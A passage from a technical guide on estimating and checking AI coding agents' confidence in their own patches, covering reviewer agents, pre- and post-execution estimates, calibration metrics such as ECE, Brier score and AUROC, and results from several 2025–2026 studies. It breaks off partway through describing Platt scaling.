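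Bouchard and Chauhan compared these methods using three extra runs per task. Agreement on actions had the highest average AUROC, at 0.71. The model's review of its own run and a judge's comparison of outcomes each averaged about 0.69, token probabilities 0.63, and agreement between closing messages 0.60. The averages for actions, self-review and token probabilities are biased upward because they use the best of several formulas for each model and task set, chosen after the fact. All five averages come from customer service and tool-calling tasks, not software repair.

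Repeated runs can produce the same wrong answer. *EGSS* (2026) warns that several attempts at a software task may converge on a plausible but wrong fix. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a bug in the astronomy package Astropy for which three of four different agents produced the same incomplete patch.

This problem is worse when the agent rarely succeeds. GPT-4o mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most comparisons were between two failures, and the AUROC of the judge's comparison fell to 0.34. New coding agents also rarely succeed on hard tasks. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once but succeeded in only 10.1% of its attempts, so even on the tasks it could solve, it failed nearly two times in three. If the failed patches resemble each other, a confidence estimate based on agreement will rank them above the correct one.

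*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that the more consistent models tended to be more accurate. This may help in choosing a model, but it doesn't establish that a given model's runs are more likely to succeed on the tasks where it is more consistent.

Asking an agent to predict the results of repeated runs can't replace doing the runs. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often a repeated analysis would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the results of actual repeats when the data contained a real effect, and 0.18 when it didn't.

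### Review by a second agent

A reviewing agent receives the task, the code and the finished patch, inspects the project and estimates the probability that the patch is correct. This method is the closest to what the engineer would do herself, and it requires one more agent run.

A reviewing model's reliability depends on which agent wrote the patches. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) kept the reviewing models fixed and gave them patches from 35 agent submissions for the same 250 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers accepted a larger share of the good patches from stronger agents, but the share of bad patches they accepted rose faster. When patches for the same task were compared, the correlation between an agent's success rate and the reviewers' false acceptances was about 0.82, though the cause is uncertain. An engineer who has tested a reviewer on one agent therefore can't assume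 it will be as reliable on that agent's successor.

### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of when to ask. For their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the required changes average 107 lines across four files, they had further agents, built on the same model as the one that did the work, estimate the probability of success from 0 to 100:

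- Before execution, the estimating agent saw the task description and the project's code.
- During execution, it saw the run so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After execution, it saw the task and the project with the finished patch applied. In one version the prompt asked whether the patch was correct, and in another it told the agent to look for bugs first.

All the estimating agents had read-only access so they couldn't see test results. The table gives the results before and after execution. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and observed success across confidence bins.

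| Model and observed success | Estimate | Mean | ECE | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) |
| | After, bug-finding | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 (none given) |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 (none given) |
| | After, bug-finding | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
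| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
| | After, bug-finding | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

Every mean estimate was far above the observed success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful runs were below 30%.

GPT-5.2-Codex succeeds 35% of the time. Giving every task a confidence of 35% would produce a Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and label, where lower is better) of 0.23, while the model's best score in the table's three settings was 0.31. For the other two models too, the raw estimates were less accurate as probabilities than the model's overall success rate.

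Asking before execution gave a higher AUROC than the ordinary review afterwards for all three models: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. None of these differences is statistically significant. If the timing made no difference and the three results were independent, asking first would still score higher on all three models one time in eight. The abstract on the ICLR conference's page reports the advantage without mentioning that it isn't statistically significant.

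If the advantage is real, the likely reason is that a finished patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before execution, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, noting that it would be hard to know the exact name the browser engine uses for the setting. The reviewer of the finished patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. This is one example picked from a hundred tasks, so it is weak evidence for the explanation.

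Agents favouring their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a small check with 25 patches, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini 3 Pro's, while Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT-5.2-Codex's. The estimates were too high in every pairing, so using a different model as reviewer doesn't remove the overconfidence.

### Confidence falls during runs that succeed, too

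Confidence fell as the work went on in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. A fall in confidence would let the engineer stop a failing run early if it happened only when the run was going wrong.

| Model | Mean at 25% / 50% / 75% of steps | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% / 63% / 47% | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% / 80% / 67% | 0.49 / 0.64 / 0.64 |
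| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% / 37% / 17% | 0.62 / 0.52 / 0.52 |

However, confidence fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed. The two groups' averages stayed within five percentage points of each other throughout. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more in its successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in its failed runs. That difference is nominally significant (*p* = 0.04), but with three models tested, at least one such result would occur by chance about one time in nine.

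For GPT-5.2-Codex, ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, while AUROC stayed at 0.53. Its estimates moved closer to the 35% success rate but became no better at distinguishing failures from successes. Claude Opus 4.5 overcorrected and was ten points underconfident by the last checkpoint. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes, each value has a margin of error of roughly ±0.13 to ±0.14.

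Half-finished work may simply look unfinished, whether or not the run will succeed. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, so any test of a mid-run estimate should include that baseline. Operators also don't know in advance how many steps a live run will take, so they can't place a checkpoint at exactly 75% of it, as Kaddour and colleagues could.

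### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

The bug-finding prompt told the reviewer to look for edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail, instead of judging whether it was correct. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. The share of failed patches with a confidence estimate of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%. The bug-finding review averaged 23.4 steps and $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary review.

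In one case, an agent had to make a missing book identifier appear in the search results of Open Library, an online catalogue. Its patch, which failed, added one line requesting the identifier from the database. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the surrounding code and estimated an 85% chance that the patch was correct. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the output, and estimated 25%.

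Calibration can improve because the reviewer lowers all its estimates by a similar amount, which helps if they were too high. It can also improve because the reviewer lowers its estimates more for bad patches, which also helps distinguish good patches from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues told these effects apart by comparing the average drop in the estimates for successful and failed patches.

| Model | Drop for successful patches | Drop for failed patches | AUROC, ordinary to bug-finding |
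|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost uniformly. A correction fitted on labelled runs, such as Platt scaling, can do the same without doubling the cost of the review. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, estimates fell more for failed patches than for successful ones, which suggests that the reviewers found real faults. Neither difference is significant (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09), so it is plausible but unproven that the review helps these models separate failed patches from successful ones.

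### Combining the estimates

A confidence estimate made before a task rests on different information from one made afterwards, so combining them could help. Kaddour and colleagues tried taking the average, the lower and the higher of the two.

Taking the lower of the two estimates improved calibration over the ordinary review, reducing ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5. The bug-finding review alone was even better calibrated. The higher estimate had the best AUROC for GPT-5.2-Codex (0.68) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.65), but was overconfident by 44 and 46 points. It didn't improve ranking for Gemini 3 Pro because nearly all of that model's estimates before execution were close to 100%. Averaging the two estimates rarely beat the better one. An engineer who plans to correct the numbers anyway might prefer the higher estimate for its ranking, but the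 gain is small and could be noise in a sample of 100 tasks.

When the three models agreed, they were usually wrong. If any estimate above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three made the same prediction before execution on 87% of tasks and were right on only 13% of those. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Both accuracy rates are too low for agreement to be much use in accepting patches.

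### How far the results carry

The main weakness is the small sample. Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC is based on just 22 successful runs, and most of the intervals for the other models include 0.5. Faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro also mislabel some runs, which tends to pull AUROC towards 0.5, so the agents may have told correct patches from incorrect ones somewhat better than the reported AUROCs indicate.

Kaddour and colleagues also used only prompts, with no training in estimation. A reviewer that writes and runs its own tests might do better than one that only reads, especially given Xuan and colleagues' findings on verification tools. However, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports only a small advantage for a newer estimator on SWE-bench Verified, and concludes that it is hard to predict there whether a patch will fail.

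All three models date from late 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the full design on their successors. The closest test is a preliminary experiment in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026). It used ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The agents scored their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average and gave high scores even to failed work. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, in several cases estimating a score in the mid-90s when the actual score was below 50.

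Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than ten points. It gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. It averaged 96.8% on these tasks and so had almost no room to overrate itself, which makes its low estimates weak evidence that newer models have better judgement. On one of its few bad runs, a rebuild of the PHP language, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed around 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

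These self-scores estimate the share of tests passed, not the probability that a patch works. A patch that passes 90% of its tests still fails if the task requires all of them. The experiment suggests that overconfidence did not end with the models of 2025, but it does not show whether asking for the estimate earlier or asking the agent to look for bugs still helps.

### Which estimate for which decision

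The engineer has little choice but to ask for an estimate beforehand when deciding whether to start a task, though the results for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 give only weak support for doing so. She should use the estimate to rank tasks, perhaps taking the lowest-ranked bugs herself, and not as a literal probability of success. She should also check on her fitting set that the estimates vary, because an agent that gives 99% to everything, as Gemini 3 Pro nearly did, can't help her rank tasks. Since an unsuccessful run may waste only about 15 minutes of computing, a low estimate is a stronger reason to plan a careful review than to withhold the task.

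Falling confidence is a poor reason to stop a run midway, because stopping on this basis would end good runs about as often as bad ones. A fixed limit on steps or spending is easier to defend. Stopping early because success looks certain is also risky. According to *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026), it is safe only if runs with such high confidence succeed at the stated rate.

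The bug-finding review is the best starting point for deciding whether to accept a finished patch. The extra $0.29 is trivial next to an hour of her reading time. She should run both kinds of review on her fitting set and keep the ordinary one if the bug-finding prompt only lowers every confidence estimate, as it did with GPT-5.2-Codex. For a patch where a mistake would be far worse than losing ten hours, she can also run the same task afresh several times and compare what the patches do. Any disagreement is a reason to read the code, while agreement is weak evidence that the patch is correct.

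## Comparing expected with observed success

Once each run in her testing set has a confidence and a success label, the engineer can check whether the two agree. She starts with the overall gap between them, which takes the fewest runs to measure. She then uses measures that need more data to find where the confidences go wrong and how well they rank the runs.

### The overall gap

For *N* runs with confidences *cᵢ* and success labels *yᵢ*, the overall gap is

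(1/*N*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*),

which is expected minus observed success, or 0.40 for the ten invented runs. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the standard error of their mean is 0.44/√10, or 0.14, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.09 to 0.71. With 100 runs and the same spread, she would know the gap to within about 0.09 either way.

Ten runs are still enough to show that these confidences are too high. If the confidences were true probabilities and the runs were independent, six or more of the ten would fail only about 0.3% of the time.

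An agent with no overall gap between expected and observed success can still be badly calibrated. If the engineer halves all ten confidences, expected success drops to 0.40 and the gap disappears. But four of the six runs with halved confidences between 0.41 and 0.49 succeeded, while the four runs below 0.40 all failed. The halved confidences are too low for the first group and too high for the second, and these errors cancel in the average.

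### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows those errors separately. The engineer sorts the runs into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of width 0.1, and plots each bin's observed success against its mean confidence. The agent is calibrated in bins whose points lie on the diagonal, overconfident in those below it and underconfident in those above it. The ten runs fall into five of the ten bins.

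| Bin | Runs | Mean confidence | Observed success | Gap | Gap × share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.945 | 0.75 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.068 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.148 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.058 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.048 |

All five points lie below the diagonal. The agent looks worst between 0.7 and 0.8, where both runs failed. But two runs are very little evidence. Even if both confidences were exactly right, both runs would fail about one time in fifteen. The engineer should print the number of runs beside each point so that nobody reads too much into a bin with few runs.

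### Expected calibration error

ECE condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by each bin's share of the runs:

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) |*c̄_b* − *ȳ_b*|,

where *n_b* is the number of runs in bin *b*, *c̄_b* is their mean confidence and *ȳ_b* is their observed success. Adding up the last column of the table gives 0.40. This equals the overall gap because every occupied bin is overconfident, so no errors cancel. For the halved confidences, whose overall gap was zero, ECE is 0.25.

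ECE depends on the number of bins. With twenty bins instead of ten, the ECE of the ten runs rises to 0.45, and with a separate bin for every run it reaches 0.47, because narrower bins separate successes and failures that had partly cancelled out. Wider bins can hide errors. Suppose half of an agent's runs have a confidence of 0.6 and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.9 and succeed 70% of the time. With ten bins, ECE is 0.20. With two bins, all the runs fall into the upper bin, where mean confidence and observed success are both 0.75, so ECE is zero.

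ECE is also too high in small samples. A bin's observed success will miss its true success rate by chance, and ECE counts every miss as an error, whichever direction it goes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent has 100 runs with confidences spread evenly, so that each of the ten bins holds ten runs. In a bin with success probability *p*, observed success has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10), and the average size of a miss is about 0.8 times that. Over bins centred on 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, √(*p*(1 − *p*)) averages 0.40. The expected result is therefore

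ECE ≈ 0.8 × 0.40/√10 ≈ 0.10,

although the agent's true calibration error is zero. With 1,000 runs, it would be about 0.03.

This matters for the mid-run estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study, which also had 100 runs per model. At the last checkpoint, GPT-5.2-Codex had a mean confidence of 47% and succeeded on 35% of the tasks, a gap of 0.12, while its ECE was 0.19. Chance alone could produce the extra 0.07, but it can't explain the ECE of 0.42 for finished patches, where the overall gap was already 0.38.

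In simulations with a known true calibration error, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the bias in estimates of that error grows as the true error shrinks. An evaluator comparing a fairly well-calibrated agent with a very well-calibrated one will therefore tend to underestimate the difference in their calibration.

### Better estimates of calibration error

*Adaptive bins* hold equal numbers of runs instead of covering equal ranges of confidence. Agents often state confidences between 0.7 and 1.0, so most equal-width bins are empty or nearly empty. Splitting the ten runs into five pairs gives an ECE of 0.41, close to the original 0.40, but no bin depends on a single run. The number of bins still matters, because too few hide errors and too many add noise. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024)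 derives upper limits on the bias for both kinds of bin and uses them to find the number of bins that minimizes it.

*Debiased estimators* subtract the error expected from chance. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) approximates the noise in each bin with a normal distribution, estimates how much this noise raises ECE, and subtracts that amount. It calls the correction a heuristic for ordinary ECE. It also notes that the overestimate can differ between models, so uncorrected figures may rank two agents in the wrong order. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* ran simulations of perfect calibration, in which a debiased estimator with equal-sized bins was the least biased of the methods that also worked under realistic conditions.

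*Smoothed estimators* don't use bins. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) lists Smooth ECE among the remedies for binning bias. To estimate the success rate at a confidence of 0.90, a smoothed estimator averages over all runs, giving more weight to those with confidences near 0.90. Runs at 0.89 and 0.91 count equally, whereas ten equal-width bins would separate them. The evaluator still has to choose how quickly the weights fall off, and a poor choice can be as harmful as poorly chosen bins. In the same 2020 simulations, the smoothed estimator did best under perfect calibration but was badly biased in realistic cases.

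*V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates calibration error by fitting a correction to the confidences on some of the runs and measuring how much it improves the predictions on the others. If the confidences were already accurate, the correction brings no improvement. A badly fitted correction makes this estimate too low, whereas noise makes ordinary ECE too high, so an evaluator who reports both has a rough range for the calibration error.

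The engineer also needs to know how much a result could change with a different sample. She can bootstrap by resampling whole tasks to get intervals for the overall gap and for the Brier score and AUROC below. For ECE, bootstrap intervals are misleading when calibration is good, because each resample adds noise to the noise already in the data. For the perfectly calibrated agent with 100 runs, the resampled values would average about √2 × 0.10, or 0.14, and the interval would usually exclude the true value of zero. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an interval for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, using an estimator that accounts for the noise.

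A simpler check, which needs no special estimator, is to simulate the ECE of a perfectly calibrated agent. The engineer keeps the agent's confidences and draws new success labels at random, treating each confidence as the true probability of success. She does this several thousand times, calculating ECE each time. If the agent's actual ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated values, chance alone is unlikely to explain it. She should use one run per task, since repeated runs of a task aren't independent.

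### The Brier score

Even a perfectly measured ECE doesn't measure whether the confidences are useful. The constant agent from the first section has an ECE of zero because it gives every run its base rate of 0.40, but those identical confidences can't be used to separate likely successes from likely failures.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and success label:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

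The squared differences for the ten runs add up to 3.31, so the score is 0.331. The constant agent scores 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the ten confidences are worse as probabilities than the base rate alone.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an agent gets its best expected score by stating its true probability of success. If that probability is *p* and the agent states *c*, its expected score is

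*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on what the agent states, and the term before it is zero only when *c* = *p*. An agent with a 60% chance of success has an expected score of 0.24 if it states 0.6 and 0.33 if it states 0.9. If the score were the absolute difference |*c* − *y*| instead, the same agent's expected score would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.0, so it would do best by exaggerating its confidence.

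One can split the Brier score into three parts. With *ȳ* as the observed success over all runs, and all runs in a bin having the same confidence,

Brier score = Σ (*n_b*/*N*)(*c̄_b* − *ȳ_b*)² − Σ (*n_b*/*N*)(*ȳ_b* − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*).

- The calibration term measures how far each bin's confidence is from its observed success. It is like ECE with squared gaps, and for the ten runs it is 0.205.
- Resolution measures how far the bins' success rates differ from the overall rate. It is subtracted because an agent that separates good runs from bad ones deserves a better score. Here it is 0.115.
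- Base-rate uncertainty, *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*), is the score of a constant forecast at the base rate, here 0.24. It depends on how often the agent succeeds and not on its confidences.

The sum is 0.205 − 0.115 + 0.24 = 0.330. The missing 0.001 comes from slight variation in confidence within the bins. If the engineer could replace each bin's confidence with its true success rate, the calibration term would vanish and leave 0.24 − 0.115 = 0.125, about half the constant agent's score. DeGroot and Fienberg called this remainder refinement. The 0.125 is too optimistic because most bins contain only one or two runs, so chance inflates resolution as it does ECE.

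Raw Brier scores are hard to compare between agents because they depend partly on how often each agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its tasks can score 0.048 by giving every run a confidence of 0.95. An agent that succeeds on half its tasks scores 0.25 by giving every run a confidence of 0.50, though neither agent's forecasts distinguish the runs that will succeed from those that will fail. A fair comparison measures each agent's score against the score it would get by always forecasting its own success rate.

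### AUROC

AUROC measures only the ranking. For every pair of one successful and one failed run, the evaluator checks whether the successful run has the higher confidence:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (successes × failures).

The ten runs contain 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one success and one failure. Runs 1 and 2 rank above all six failures, run 4 ranks above five of them, and run 6 ranks above four. That makes 21 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 21/24 = 0.875. Halving every confidence doesn't change the AUROC, because the order stays the same.

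Agents often state round numbers, which creates ties, and AUROC depends on how ties are counted. If the engineer rounds the ten confidences to the nearest 0.1, AUROC is 0.85 when ties count half, as in Princeton University's *Methodology*, and 0.79 when they count as zero. Counting ties as zero would also give the constant agent, whose confidences are all tied, a score of zero instead of the 0.5 that represents chance.

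In a small sample, a single wrong label can also change AUROC a lot. If run 3 actually succeeded but a faulty test rejected it, correcting the label raises AUROC from 0.875 to 0.96. If instead run 2 failed and the tests missed it, the correction lowers AUROC to 0.76.

The following table shows all four measures for the ten runs and for the two invented agents from the first section. The sorting agent gives a confidence of 0.9 for its four successes and 0.8 for its six failures.

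| | Overall gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten runs | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.331 | 0.875 |
| Ten runs, confidences halved | 0 | 0.25 | 0.199 | 0.875 |
| Constant agent | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| Sorting agent | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.388 | 1 |

The sorting agent has the worst Brier score and the best ranking. An engineer who picked an agent by Brier score alone would reject it, although it is the only one that ranks every good patch above every broken one. She needs at least one measure of calibration and one of discrimination. (AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so it won't tell her the selective risk at the one she uses.)

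### What 15 agents scored

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Princeton University's tracker, applied these measures to agents built on 15 models.

| Developer | Models and release dates |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), GPT-4o mini (July 2024), o1 (December 2024), GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning (December 2025), GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
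| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) |

The agents worked on 165 questions from GAIA and on τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, such as changing a booking. Because 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, the main results use the other 26. The protocol called for five runs of each task. After each run, the agent saw the full record and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt explained what each range of numbers meant and listed things to consider, such as whether the agent had met any errors. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because users of commercial models usually can't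 see the models' internal states, so their results cover only stated confidence.

Princeton University reports calibration as 1 − ECE, so higher is better. Averaged over the two benchmarks, calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93, while AUROC ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75. The following averages are for the 15 agents, sorted by success rate and split into three groups of five.

| Group | Success rates | Mean calibration score | Mean AUROC |
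|---|---|---|---|
| Five most successful | 71% to 80% | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Middle five | 50% to 67% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Five least successful | 17% to 47% | 0.54 | 0.60 |

More successful agents are much better calibrated but only slightly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, has an AUROC of 0.54, tied for the lowest in the table.

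Rabanser and colleagues conclude that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. They suggest that τ-bench gives an agent more clues, since the simulated customer responds to what the agent does and the agent has fewer actions to choose from. They also suggest that developers have become better at reducing overconfidence through training.

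Much of the improvement in calibration may come from rising success rates, without any change in confidence. An agent that always reports 90% confidence is overconfident by 70 points when it succeeds 20% of the time and by 10 points when it succeeds 80% of the time. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages list τ-bench results separately, so they can be used to check this explanation. If an agent is overconfident in every confidence bin, its expected success rate equals its observed success rate plus ECE. This should be approximately true here, because Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in all the agents on this benchmark.

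| Model | Observed success | ECE | Implied expected success | Brier score | Constant forecast's Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.205 | 0.671 | 0.88 | 0.620 | 0.163 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.603 | 0.272 | 0.88 | 0.305 | 0.239 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.795 | 0.110 | 0.91 | 0.156 | 0.163 | 0.72 |

The implied confidence barely changes across two years of models, so nearly all of the fall in ECE comes from the agents succeeding more often. If GPT-5.5 were given tasks as hard for it as these were for Claude 3 Haiku, and its confidence stayed near 90%, it would be just as overconfident. GPT-5.5 is also the only one of the three whose confidence predicts success better than a constant forecast equal to its own success rate, and it does so only slightly.

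GAIA provides better evidence that some agents have become less overconfident. On Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA* page, the top-ranked agent succeeds 68.5% of the time with an ECE of 0.03. Its mean confidence must therefore lie between about 66% and 72%, far below the roughly 90% on τ-bench. Its AUROC is 0.80, so its confidence also distinguishes successful runs from failed ones fairly well.

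The τ-bench figures are given to three decimals but are less precise than that. If all five runs of the 26 tasks were independent, GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.72 would have a margin of error of about 0.10. The real margin is wider because repeated runs of the same task are not independent. The improvement from 0.57 to 0.72 is therefore only modest evidence of better discrimination. Including faulty tasks can change the results by nearly as much as that improvement. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, from an earlier edition of the tracker, lists a calibration score of 0.81 and an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting on the 26 tasks without known errors. Princeton lists 0.68 and 0.62 when the faulty tasks are included.

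### Splitting the results by task and tool

Averaging over different kinds of tasks can hide calibration errors in each. In Rabanser and colleagues' reliability diagrams, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, but on τ-bench it was overconfident, like every other model. Pooling the two benchmarks would make it look better calibrated than it is on either.

Pooling can also make discrimination look better than it is. Suppose half of the engineer's tasks are corrections to the text of an invoice and half are changes to the tax rules. The agent completes 90% of the text corrections and 20% of the tax changes, and it reports a confidence of 0.9 for every text correction and 0.2 for every tax change. Over all tasks, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.85, but within each kind of task its AUROC is 0.5. Its confidence scores show only that tax changes are harder than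 text corrections, which she already knew, so they can't help her find the tax changes that are broken.

The tools an agent uses also matter. Xuan and colleagues compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs a program and returns its result or an error. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, without tools, with a prompt that let it use the tool, and after reinforcement learning to use the tool. The search tasks were factual questions from the NQ and HotpotQA collections. The code tasks were mathematics problems from the AIME competition and MATH-500, an easier set.

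The measure was mean confidence on wrong answers, which should be low. For a fair comparison, the mean included only questions that all three versions got wrong.

| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool by prompt | Tool after training | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, NQ | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | +0.07 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | +0.11 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | −0.10 |
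| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | −0.09 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | −0.08 |

Search raised the model's confidence in wrong answers by 7 to 11 points, and running code lowered it by 8 to 10 points. Xuan and colleagues report that the differences between the version without tools and the trained version are statistically significant. Their explanation is that a failed program produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent then trusts its answer more because it has searched.

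The evidence that the tools themselves cause this is weaker than it looks in the table. Each tool was used on a different subject and with a different training method, so the two were never compared on the same questions. Confidence on the mathematics questions also started much higher, at about 0.97, and had little room to rise. After the drop, it was about as high as confidence on factual questions without any tool. The test used a single model with 3 billion parameters, and Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how the pattern changes in larger models.

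Tools also change how many answers are wrong, so confidence on wrong answers doesn't determine overall calibration. On NQ, search and training raised the success rate from 15.5% to 43.1%. If the model without tools was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its average confidence exceeded its success rate by roughly 0.88 − 0.16 = 0.72. The trained search agent had an ECE of 0.53, so it was probably less overconfident overall, despite being more confident when wrong. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives a gap of 0.67 without tools, and the search agent had an ECE of 0.70, so overall calibration changed little.

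The difficulty of the task can affect calibration more than the tool does. The trained code agent had an ECE of 0.15 on MATH-500, where it solved 77% of the problems, and 0.69 on both sets of AIME problems, where it solved fewer than 20%. It was no better calibrated on the AIME problems than the search agent, even though running code had made it less confident in its wrong answers.

Changing the source that a search tool uses can also have a large effect on calibration. On a set of 1,000 factual questions, the search agent had an ECE of 0.61 and a success rate of 35% when it searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. With a commercial web search service, it answered 76% correctly, so it could have been overconfident by at most 24 points, even with 100% confidence in every answer.

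The invoicing agent often looks things up and runs code in the same run, so the engineer should record which tools each run used. She should then calculate the gap separately for runs where the agent executed tests and runs where it only read files and documentation, and do the same for kinds of task that differ in difficulty. But splitting 100 runs into five kinds leaves only 20 runs in each, enough to measure a gap to within about 20 points. An ECE calculated from 20 runs would be mostly noise, so she should compare the overall gaps and split further only as she gets more labelled runs.

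## Correcting and training an agent's confidence

If an agent's confidences are too high, the engineer can correct them through recalibration, without changing the agent. She uses the runs in her fitting set to find a function that turns each raw confidence into a more accurate probability, then applies it to every later run. Recalibration takes little effort, but it adds no information about any single run. To better separate good patches from broken ones, she needs either more information about each run or an agent trained to judge its own chances.

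### Three ways to recalibrate

*Platt scaling*, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, works on the log-odds of a confidence, *x* = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)). The log-odds are 0 for a confidence of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −2.2 for 0.1. The corrected confidence is

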